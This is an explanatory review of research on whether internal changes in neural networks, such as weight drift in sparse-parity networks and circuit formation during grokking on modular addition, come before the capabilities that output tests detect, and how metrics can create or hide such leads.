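# Evidence that internal changes in neural networks precede the capabilities they support

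## What it means for an internal change to come first

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Researchers who saved copies of a network as it trained and examined their internals have several times found changes inside the network that came before any test of its outputs showed a new capability. Some of these cases involve small networks learning logical puzzles or clock arithmetic, and others involve language models acquiring grammar, factual recall, or the ability to use earlier text in a prompt. If this pattern held generally, developers could in principle observe a capability forming, including an unwanted one, while every output test for it was still negative. Whether the evidence supports this depends a good deal on what "before" means.

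### Inside a network during training

Training begins from random weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergence that programmers choose only the algorithm that learns from data, and then have to find out what the finished model can do. At each training step, the algorithm runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers it. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

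Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of questions on which the model's top answer is right. Both are behavioural metrics, which anyone can compute from outputs alone. A capability is something a model can do, as judged by a stated test of those outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Most of what researchers know about internal changes comes from examining a series of checkpoints after the run has ended.

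Most language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of networks, describes the design as a stack of layers that read from and add to one shared stream of numbers. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it can draw on, and brings over a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. Multilayer perceptrons transform the numbers at each position separately. Since every component adds its contribution to the stream, a researcher can perform an ablation, which means deleting or neutralising one contribution to see what the model loses. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence.

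Unlike ablation, which removes part of a network, a linear probe only reads the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researcher trains a simple classifier on the activations to recover some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues warn that probes in general give no causal evidence of whether it does. Researchers use the term "progress measure" for an internal quantity that moves steadily towards a capability while the behavioural metric is still flat.

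### Measuring the lead

The lead time of an internal change is

L = t(behaviour) − t(internal)

where each t is an onset, the training step at which a measure first meets a stated criterion. Dividing by t(behaviour) gives the relative lead, L / t(behaviour), which allows comparison between a puzzle that takes a thousand steps and a language model that takes a hundred thousand. A lead of 500 steps is half the wait in the one and half a per cent of it in the other.

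Both onsets depend on the criterion. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, defines a behavioural onset as the first time accuracy reaches a threshold α, and points out that moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 can change the delay a researcher reports. (The example concerns grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted the training examples. The delay there compares two behavioural onsets, so it is not itself a lead time.)

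Internal changes are harder to date than changes in accuracy because many internal measures, unlike accuracy, have no natural scale. Suppose a progress measure climbs evenly from 0 at the start of training to 1 at step 10,000, while test accuracy passes 50 per cent at step 8,000. A researcher who dates the internal change from when the measure passes 0.1 gets an onset at step 1,000 and a lead of 7,000 steps. A researcher who uses 0.9 on the same run gets an onset at step 9,000, which puts the internal change 1,000 steps after the behaviour. A lead deserves some trust if the internal change still comes first under a reasonable range of criteria, and more if the researcher fixed those criteria before looking at the results.

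Checkpoint spacing limits which changes can be observed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it, formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models Barez and colleagues use as their case study. Checkpoints 43 billion tokens apart would miss the whole process.

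### How a score can manufacture a lag

Suppose a task takes ten steps and counts as solved only if all ten are right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on whole answers | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 120 |

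On a test of 200 questions that each take ten steps, a model that gets half its steps right will most likely score zero, the same as a model that gets none right. When its per-step accuracy reaches 0.80, it has covered 60 per cent of the distance from 0.50 to perfection, but it still gets only 11 per cent of whole answers right. Real steps are seldom independent, and errors that cluster in the same answers would make the whole-answer score rise less sharply, but it would still stay low at first and do most of its rising late.

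Suppose a researcher trains a probe that happens to track per-step competence, p, and dates the internal and behavioural onsets from when each measure passes 0.5. The internal onset comes when p reaches 0.5, but the behavioural onset comes only when p reaches about 0.93. The researcher would count all the training in between as lead time, even though only p changed. Scoring the steps individually would have given the same warning without examining the network's internals.

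Accuracy can also miss improvement on a single question. In an example from Zhao's monograph, the probability a model gives to the correct class rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item, but accuracy stays at zero because a wrong class remains slightly more probable. The loss on those items would fall from 4.6 to 0.8.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic became central to a dispute about large models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their examples, scores stayed near the floor and then rose sharply with scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models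 grow, so the chance of getting one token right, p = e^(−loss), rises smoothly too. A metric that requires k correct tokens then gives a score of roughly p^k, which stays near zero before rising sharply. A metric with partial credit changes gradually. Their example was token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to reach the right answer, which is approximately k(1 − p).

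"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance instead of accuracy, performance improved gradually with model size. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy, which a small test could not detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. Google's LaMDA models jumped on some of these tasks under one of the two metrics, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in predicted probabilities. The researchers also produced apparent "emergent" abilities in small image networks by choosing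 a harsh enough metric.

The argument concerned model size, although the same arithmetic works equally well for training steps. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that some reported ones looked like mirages. According to a CSET explainer, the US House Science Committee nonetheless wrote that the paper had "debunked" the earlier work. CSET also cautions that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps, and that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, because a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it.

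Later work challenged the stronger claim that every jump is an artefact. Du and colleagues followed their models through training and found that accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, stayed around 25 per cent until the pretraining loss dropped to about 2.2, and then climbed. The same pattern appeared when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option or with the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training that coincide across several continuous measures of linguistic structure, including word length and vocabulary. Because these are measures of language, they are more direct evidence about whether thresholding produces the jumps than about what happened inside the network.

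Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated training runs while changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights. Around the model sizes where jumps appear, the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures. In one experiment, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter model 80 times and trained each copy on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mix, some copies ended near 0 per cent because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached 25 per cent or better. The clusters remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, so thresholding cannot fully explain the jumps. In the team's explanation, the probability of success still changes gradually with scale, although each run either succeeds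 or fails.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) complicated Schaeffer's earlier picture by tracing multiple-choice scores back to the probabilities that produce them. On ARC Challenge, one of their twelve benchmarks, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of questions. When they rescaled that probability relative to the listed options, the share fell to 40 per cent, because the probabilities of the wrong options fluctuate as well. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlations, so a continuous metric does not guarantee a predictable curve. And when a multiple-choice metric stays flat for a stretch, as it did on MMLU, the raw probability of the right answer may already have been rising.

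Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not others, and they regard it as an open question which jumps reflect a real change of mechanism. To show a convincing lead, an internal measure therefore has to change before even the most sensitive behavioural metric available. If it changes before accuracy but in step with the loss on the same task, the change was already detectable in the model's outputs.

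### Four claims inside one word

The claim that an internal change "precedes" a capability can mean any of four things: that the change happened earlier, that the capability depended on it, that someone watching the training run could have recognised it at the time, or that someone could have used it to predict which capability would arrive or when. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another, so every case from sparse parity onwards has to be assessed on all four.

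Being earlier is the easiest property to establish, but also the least informative. It requires L to stay positive under different criteria and against a continuous score. However, many things happen early in training. For example, a language model has to distinguish digits before it can add, but that alone is not a sign that it will soon learn addition.

Showing that a capability depends on an internal change requires intervention. Ablating a component in the finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not that the component's formation produced the capability. To support that claim, researchers have to block, delay or speed up the formation during training and check whether the capability's emergence changes with it. Null results are also hard to interpret, because other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Zhao's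 monograph sets a stricter standard, which requires a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes the ability, an intervention on the activations that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold.

There is less evidence that an observer could recognise the change when it happens. Researchers typically work out the finished mechanism, build a progress measure from it, and then compute that measure on saved checkpoints. Nobody could have done that during the first run, because the mechanism was not yet finished. Such a task-specific measure may still work in a second run of the same task. A general-purpose measure, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism, could in principle work the first time, but the observer would have to distinguish the meaningful movement from all the others. Barez and colleagues describe nearly all existing demonstrations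 as retrospective.

An observer might recognise that a circuit is forming without knowing whether the capability will arrive in a hundred steps or ten thousand, or what the circuit will do. Forecasting also requires studying networks that never acquire the capability, because researchers who examine only those that did cannot learn how often the same internal change occurs without the capability following. The clusters that Zhao, Qin and colleagues found imply that runs with the same set-up can end with or without the capability, so a useful precursor would have to appear in runs that later acquire it and be absent, or at least weaker, in the rest.

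## Sparse parity: progress in the weights while accuracy stays at chance

Sparse parity is a small logical puzzle in which researchers can follow a network's internal change weight by weight, and they have mathematically proved part of the explanation for that change. The input is a string of n bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label y is the product of the bits at k fixed positions, called the relevant bits, so it is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The network has to predict the label of new strings without being told which bits are relevant. This task is called (n, k)-parity, and it is sparse when k is much smaller than n.

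The task is hard because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. Suppose the relevant bits are 1 and 2, and a learner guesses 1 and 3. It predicts x₁x₃, while the label is x₁x₂. Multiplying the two gives x₂x₃ (since x₁² = 1), which is +1 for half of all strings and −1 for the other half. The guess is therefore right exactly half the time, and so is a guess of bits 4 and 5, neither of which is relevant. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and 19,599 of them score 50 per cent. In the ten-step arithmetic task described earlier, a bigger test or partial credit would have revealed the improvement. Here, a learner that guesses whole sets of bits gets the same accuracy from every wrong set, so its accuracy can't show whether it is getting closer.

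Sparse parity is hard because of the computation it requires. About k log n examples are enough in principle to determine the answer, but a learner that works only from noisy averages over the data needs on the order of n^k such averages, which is hardly better than trying every set of k bits. Gradient descent with imprecise gradients is subject to the same limit.

### Long plateaus and sudden drops

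In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, the source of the term "hidden progress", Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on this task in fifteen main configurations. These included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped activation functions, and PolyNets, which multiply k weighted sums together. They tried n = 10, 20 and 30 with k = 2, 3 and 4, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random initial weights and three loss functions. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. Small transformers also learned the task, but less reliably.

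For small instances only, the number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), close to the theoretical limit. The exponent got worse as n increased.

In almost every configuration, error stayed near 50 per cent for most of the run and then fell abruptly. Every batch consisted of fresh strings, so the networks were not memorising a training set before error fell. The loss was also flat, even though it is a continuous measure. The exception was wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power. With large batches, their error fell steadily from the start, so none of their progress was hidden. Barak and colleagues left open why the activation function makes this difference.

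### Evidence against random search

Random search would also produce a long flat stretch in accuracy followed by sudden success. If training worked this way, there would be no earlier internal change to find.

Barak and colleagues first tested this without looking inside the networks. They ran one training set-up a million times with different random choices and recorded when each run succeeded. If training were a memoryless search, equally likely to succeed on every try, about 0.7 per cent of the runs (some 7,000) should have succeeded within the first hundredth of the median time. None succeeded that early.

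They then restarted training from the same initial weights with different random batches. The loss curves and convergence times stayed similar, whereas changing the initial weights changed both considerably. The initial weights therefore largely determine how long accuracy stays at chance, which is hard to reconcile with a search driven by the randomness of the batches.

In a third test, the team widened the networks. If the neurons were searching independently, convergence time would fall in proportion to width. With k = 3 and n = 30, 40 and 50, the team increased the width to as many as three million neurons, but convergence times levelled off. The extra width mainly eliminated the slowest runs.

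Networks also learned the task when the researchers flipped 49 per cent of the labels at random. This suggests that they weren't using Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, which finds the relevant bits quickly if every label is correct but breaks down under that kind of noise.

### The Fourier gap in a single neuron

The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that a neuron's gradient is not a guess about a whole set of bits. Take one ReLU neuron, which computes the weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Set all its weights to 1 and train it with the correlation loss, −yŷ, where ŷ is the neuron's output. Averaged over all possible strings, the gradient on weight i is

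g_i = −E[ y · x_i · 1(x₁ + … + x_n > 0) ]

The last factor is 1 when most of the bits are +1 and 0 when most are −1 (n is odd, so there are no ties).

If bit i is relevant, it already appears in y, so multiplying y by x_i cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, multiplying adds it and gives a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient measures how strongly the majority switch correlates with this product, which is a parity of k − 1 bits for a relevant bit and k + 1 bits for an irrelevant one. These correlations are Fourier coefficients of majority. They are larger in magnitude for the smaller parities, and the difference in magnitude is the Fourier gap.

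With n = 5 and k = 2, the calculation fits on a page. Of the 32 possible strings, only the 16 with a majority of +1s contribute. One of these has five +1s, five have four and ten have three.

| Weight | y · x_i | Sum over the 16 strings | Gradient (minus the sum, divided by 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each relevant bit | the other relevant bit | 6 | −0.1875 |
| Each irrelevant bit | a product of three bits | −2 | +0.0625 |

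These values match the Fourier coefficients of the five-bit majority function, 3/8 and −1/8, after halving them and reversing their signs. The halving is needed because the switch runs from 0 to 1, while majority runs from −1 to 1. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so the two relevant weights rise and the three irrelevant ones fall from the first step. This single neuron cannot compute the parity, but the sign of its gradient already differs between the relevant and irrelevant bits.

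The gap shrinks quickly as the task grows, roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). With 101 bits, the gradient on a relevant weight is about 0.04 for k = 2 and 0.0004 for k = 4. Averaging over about 300 examples reduces the sampling noise to the size of the k = 2 gradient, and reducing it to the size of the k = 4 gradient takes about three million. In a batch of 32, the k = 4 gradient is far smaller than the noise. But it points the same way at every step, so its total effect grows in proportion to the number of steps t, while the accumulated noise grows only as √t.

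Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn parity this way, but under narrower conditions than in their experiments. The proof requires an even k, initial weights of ±1 and batches of around n^k examples. With batches that large, a single step is enough to identify the relevant bits, so the proof shows where the signal comes from but not how it accumulates slowly over small batches. For other initial weights, they had only numerical evidence. They calculated the gap exactly in small cases and found that it was often comparable to the majority function's. In one type of neuron, the gap grew during training, which their theory does not explain.

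The number of steps before accuracy rises above chance therefore depends heavily on batch size. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can learn sparse parity in about log n steps, with batches of roughly n^(k−1) examples.

But sampling noise cannot be the only cause of the delay. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trained networks on the (20, 6) task using all 2²⁰ possible strings at every step, which makes the gradient exact. Training still took more than 2,000 steps. They point out that using the first gradient directly would require a learning rate of about n^k, which is numerically infeasible.

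### Why error stays flat even with exact gradients

Part of the answer comes from an idealised network, the disjoint-PolyNet, which Barak and colleagues designed so that they could solve its training exactly. They split the n inputs into k equal blocks with one relevant bit in each. The network computes a weighted sum for every block and multiplies the k sums together. In this design the average gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight. On each relevant weight, descent pushes upwards with a force equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones share a single value v, which obeys

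dv/dt = v^(k−1)

The larger v gets, the faster it grows. By Theorem 6 of the paper, when k is at least 3 and training proceeds in infinitely small steps, this network's error is at least 49 per cent for nearly all the time before it reaches zero. That share of the time approaches 100 per cent as the blocks get longer.

With four blocks of 100 bits, solving the equation gives v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. Error drops below 49 per cent only when v reaches about 5, because until then the 99 irrelevant weights in each block obscure the relevant one. v reaches 5 at t = 0.48, which is 96 per cent of the time it takes to become infinite.

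The lead depends on the criterion used to date the internal change, even here, where there is no noise and the equation is known. Dating the change from a 10 per cent rise in v gives a relative lead of 82 per cent, while dating it from a doubling of v gives 22 per cent.

The theorem is about error, but the average loss in this network, which is exactly −v^k, starts to fall immediately. In the four-block example, though, the outputs vary so widely between strings that at the start of training it would take about 100 million test strings for the signal to equal the sampling noise. By the time v reaches 5, about 600 would be enough. The early progress is therefore present in the outputs, but a test of ordinary size would not detect it.

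A more specific output test seems to give little extra warning of the improvement. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, measured how strongly a network's predictions correlated with each input bit on the (100, 6) task. Strong correlations with the six relevant bits appeared during the sudden improvement, around step 10.2 million, and faded afterwards. The researchers also used checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the improvement to teach a much smaller network, which reached 100 per cent accuracy only with the middle one. So at the first checkpoint, after 9.7 million steps, the outputs still contained too little information about the relevant bits to help another network much.

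### Weight movement as a progress measure

In one of two analyses of the weights, Barak and colleagues plotted them individually and saw the relevant ones gradually separate from the rest while loss and accuracy were flat. The loss began to fall visibly only once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. A researcher has to know which bits are relevant to see progress in such a plot, so the measure is task-specific.

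The second measure does not need the answer:

ρ = ‖w_t − w_0‖_∞

The progress measure is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. For networks with several neurons, it is the largest change anywhere in the first layer. Because of the Fourier gap, relevant weights drift steadily while irrelevant ones mostly jitter. An irrelevant weight's distance from its starting value grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so after enough steps the weight that has moved furthest is a relevant one.

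Training on pure noise also moves the weights, so a rising ρ is not enough by itself to show that the network is learning. The researchers compared training on parity with training on noise, and found that ρ under parity was clearly distinguishable from the largest of n undirected random walks while loss and accuracy showed no progress. Using ρ to detect progress therefore requires a reference for how far the weights would have moved if there had been nothing to learn.

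This is thin evidence of lead time. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps to predict the time left until success, and they admit that this includes trivial cases, such as the step counter of a program that checks every possible set in a fixed order. They described their experiments with ρ as preliminary and did not try to characterise how it evolves. They also set no criterion for the onset of a change in ρ and did not test how accurately ρ forecasts the drop in error.

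Later experiments suggest caution in interpreting weight movement. Liu and colleagues found that networks often learn faster from a small dataset used repeatedly than from a larger one. On the (20, 6) task, full-batch training on 2¹⁴ strings took 1,500 steps. Training on a small dataset with random labels gave a comparable speed-up. They propose that accidental imbalances in a small sample make the second layer grow, which speeds up learning in the first. If so, some weight movement helps the network learn the task sooner without containing any information about the relevant bits, and an observer could mistake it for the start of a solution.

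Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, report a case in which weight movement gave no warning that test performance would improve. Their networks had to judge whether two numbers had the same parity (both odd or both even). In four runs with a plateau lasting thousands of passes through the data, the total movement of the weights levelled off early and then hardly changed. The activity in the last hidden layer that tracked the correct rule also stayed near zero until test performance improved. Lin and Wang measured the movement of the whole network instead of the largest change in one weight, so this is not a direct test of ρ. They also reused a small training set and applied weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Still, the result is evidence against treating weight movement as a general sign that performance is about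 to improve.

### How far the mechanism extends

The Fourier gap depends on the starting weights, and the equal-sized weights in the majority example are a special case. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that for weights drawn from a bell curve, the relevant Fourier coefficients are typically exponentially small in k. For large k, gradient descent with added noise then behaves almost like a random walk and learns nothing useful in any reasonable time. This does not contradict the experiments on parities of three or four bits, where the bound is too loose to rule anything out. But on a larger parity, a network whose accuracy stays flat may be making no internal progress either.

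Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, studied the extreme case of full parity, in which every bit is relevant. Networks with random ±1 starting weights can learn this parity efficiently, but adding a large enough Gaussian perturbation to those weights prevents it. This is close to the test needed to show that the capability depends on the initial signal, because the perturbation removes that signal and the network then fails to learn. However, nobody has shown the same for the small parities on which Barak and colleagues measured ρ.

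A recent extension asks when the signal first becomes detectable. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, model a learner that receives gradients with a fixed amount of error and cannot change its first layer while those gradients read as zero. They measure the diversity of the neurons by an "effective width", the number of independent dimensions needed to approximate the neurons' responses. Neurons that respond almost identically add nearly nothing to it. For sparse parity, they derive the relation

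N × R ≈ n^(k−1)

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k, where N is the number of fresh examples and R is the effective width, for starting weights that are all positive or zero. Ten times the diversity reduces the examples needed to about a tenth. This is the nearest thing in the theory to a predicted onset for the internal change. Using it would require knowing k, and the model leaves out most of what an actual optimiser does.

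The difficulty also depends on how the inputs are distributed. With evenly balanced random bits, no relevant bit correlates with the label when k is at least 2, which is why the task is so hard. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that if each bit instead has its own random bias, the relevant bits usually do correlate with the label, and about n² examples are enough for any fixed k. Sparse parity on balanced bits is close to a worst case for visible progress, and there is no particular reason to expect learning to be so well hidden on ordinary data.

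### What an observer could have recognised

Of the cases in which an internal change comes first, sparse parity has the best-understood mechanism. Researchers have proved, in idealised settings, that the later drop in error results from the internal change. Unlike measures built from a reverse-engineered circuit, ρ could also be computed during a first training run and without knowing the relevant bits.

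But Barak and colleagues knew there was a parity to find. They chose ρ because their theory predicted a steady drift, and they could compare it with noise because the task had only one thing to learn. Someone watching an unfamiliar network could see that a weight had moved further than chance allows, but would have to look at which weights had moved to find out what the network was learning. This is easy in the first layer of a parity network, where each weight is attached to one input bit and the largest movements show which bits determine the parity. It is harder in a language model, where most weights aren't attached to a single identifiable input.

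*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) objects to weight-based measures because growing similarity to a solution does not show that the network is computing anything interpretable before it generalises. In the parity network, the relevant weights can move much of the way toward the solution while the network still has no working means of multiplying the bits together.

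## Grokking: a general solution forms before test accuracy rises

Modular addition provides stronger evidence than sparse parity. Over thousands of training steps, a small transformer develops a method that works for any two numbers while still getting most unseen sums wrong.

This is a case of grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. The parity networks had nothing to memorise, but a grokking network trains repeatedly on the same small set of examples and memorises them first.

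### The addition task

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30 per cent) and tested it on the rest.

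The transformer had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each training step was one epoch, a full pass through the training data. The researchers applied strong weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it treats numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding, the first layer of weights, converts each input into the cosine and sine of its angle. Attention and the neurons then combine the two inputs using school trigonometry:

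cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Adding the numbers has become adding two rotations. For every candidate answer c, the output weights turn the result back by the angle wc:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here means k(a+b−c) must be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a+b−c must be a multiple of 113, so c is the right answer. The network doesn't need to calculate the remainder separately, because subtracting 113 from a+b changes the angle by a whole number of turns.

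In principle one frequency would be enough, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right one scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their cosines. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

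This description fits the network closely. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits, the raw scores that the network gives each possible answer before converting them into probabilities. When the researchers deleted all frequencies except these five from the logits, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

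### Restricted and excluded loss

After working out the trained network's mechanism, Nanda and colleagues measured how much each earlier version of the network relied on it. They used a Fourier transform to write the logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves, so they could keep some frequencies and delete others.

*Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves in a+b at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do using only the rotation method.

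*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers to be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should barely affect a network that memorises, whereas a network that relies on rotation could no longer answer correctly. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network switches from memorisation to rotation, even though its training answers without the deletion remain correct throughout.

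| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Still high | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

If the internal change begins with circuit formation and the behavioural change begins with cleanup, the internal change comes 8,000 epochs earlier, a lead equal to 85 per cent of the training before cleanup. Both dates come from the shapes of the curves, and other choices would shorten the lead a great deal. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the embedding and output weights were on a few frequencies. This measure assumes only that frequencies matter and doesn't require knowing which five the network uses. The concentration rose sharply during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping.

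Restricted and excluded loss are also unusual as internal measures because they can be calculated from the network's logits for every pair, without examining its weights. The progress was present in the outputs all along, but ordinary test loss mixed it with something else. The researchers knew how to separate the two only because they had reverse-engineered the network.

### Why test accuracy waits for cleanup

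During circuit formation, the network contains both a memorising solution and a rotation circuit, and both contribute to every logit. Both favour the correct answer on training pairs, but on unseen pairs only the rotation circuit does, while the memorising solution adds scores unrelated to the correct answer.

An example with invented numbers shows why the change in accuracy looks sudden. Suppose the rotation circuit scores the right answer 3 points above the 112 wrong ones, and the memorising part moves each answer's score up or down by about 10. One of the wrong answers will nearly always score highest. If the margin grows to 8 and the interference shrinks to 2, the network gets almost everything right. Both quantities can change gradually, but accuracy mostly rises in the short period when they are similar in size. Restricted loss starts to fall earlier because it leaves out the interference.

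Weight decay drives the shift from memorised answers to the rotation circuit. Once the network has fitted the training set, the loss barely changes the weights, and weight decay moves the network towards solutions that achieve the same loss with smaller weights. The rotation circuit uses the same few waves for every pair, so it needs smaller weights than storing thousands of answers. As the circuit takes over, the memorised answers become redundant and weight decay removes them. The sum of squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup.

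Experiments that changed the training conditions support this explanation. Networks with less weight decay took much longer to grok, and networks with no regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions) never did. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together. Barez and colleagues add that Varma and colleagues used their theory of competing circuits to predict two further effects before anyone had observed them. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data. The other is "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to only partial test accuracy.

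None of these experiments blocked only the rotation circuit during training. But the capability's dependence on the circuit is less doubtful here than in most cases, because the circuit that grew during the plateau also computes the answers in the finished network. Deleting any one of the circuit's frequencies from that network raised the loss significantly.

### What an observer could have known during the run

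Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies from the finished model, so nobody could have calculated restricted loss during a first run. There are 3.8 million ways to pick five of the 56 distinct frequencies.

They also say that they cannot predict when the transition will come, because restricted loss falls fairly smoothly and they had no theory of how far it must fall before test accuracy jumps. They describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task, and the analysis behind these measures took a lot of manual work.

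A second training run would not necessarily be easier to follow. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis to other groups. A group is a set of operations in which performing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Their main example was S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as both in sequence.

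The learned method generalises the rotation trick. The network represents each element as a matrix ρ, a grid of numbers chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For each candidate c it then computes

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity, for which the trace is largest. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so Nanda's algorithm is a special case.

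S₅ has several such families of matrices, called representations. Every network Chughtai and colleagues examined used the same general algorithm, but across 50 random seeds the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many (most often two) and in what order. A measure built from one run's key representations might therefore miss the circuit forming in another run.

The three phases appeared again on S₅. Excluded loss rose throughout circuit formation, but restricted loss had only started to fall by the end of that phase. An observer relying on restricted loss would therefore have had warning for a much smaller share of the plateau than in Nanda's run.

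The team also tracked each representation separately by correlating the logits with the scores that representation would produce. This requires knowing the algorithm but not which representations a run will learn, so someone who had worked out the algorithm for one group could use the method during a new training run on the same group. In the main S₅ network, the simplest representation appeared around epoch 250, and the one responsible for most of the performance appeared around epoch 50,000. The early representation records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even, which is not enough to identify one rearrangement among 120. Its appearance was therefore a real internal change, but it did not help show when the capability would emerge.

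### Curvature that rises before generalisation

In 2026, several researchers tried measures that don't require knowing the algorithm. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) measured the shape of the loss landscape, the loss pictured as a height above a space with one dimension for each weight.

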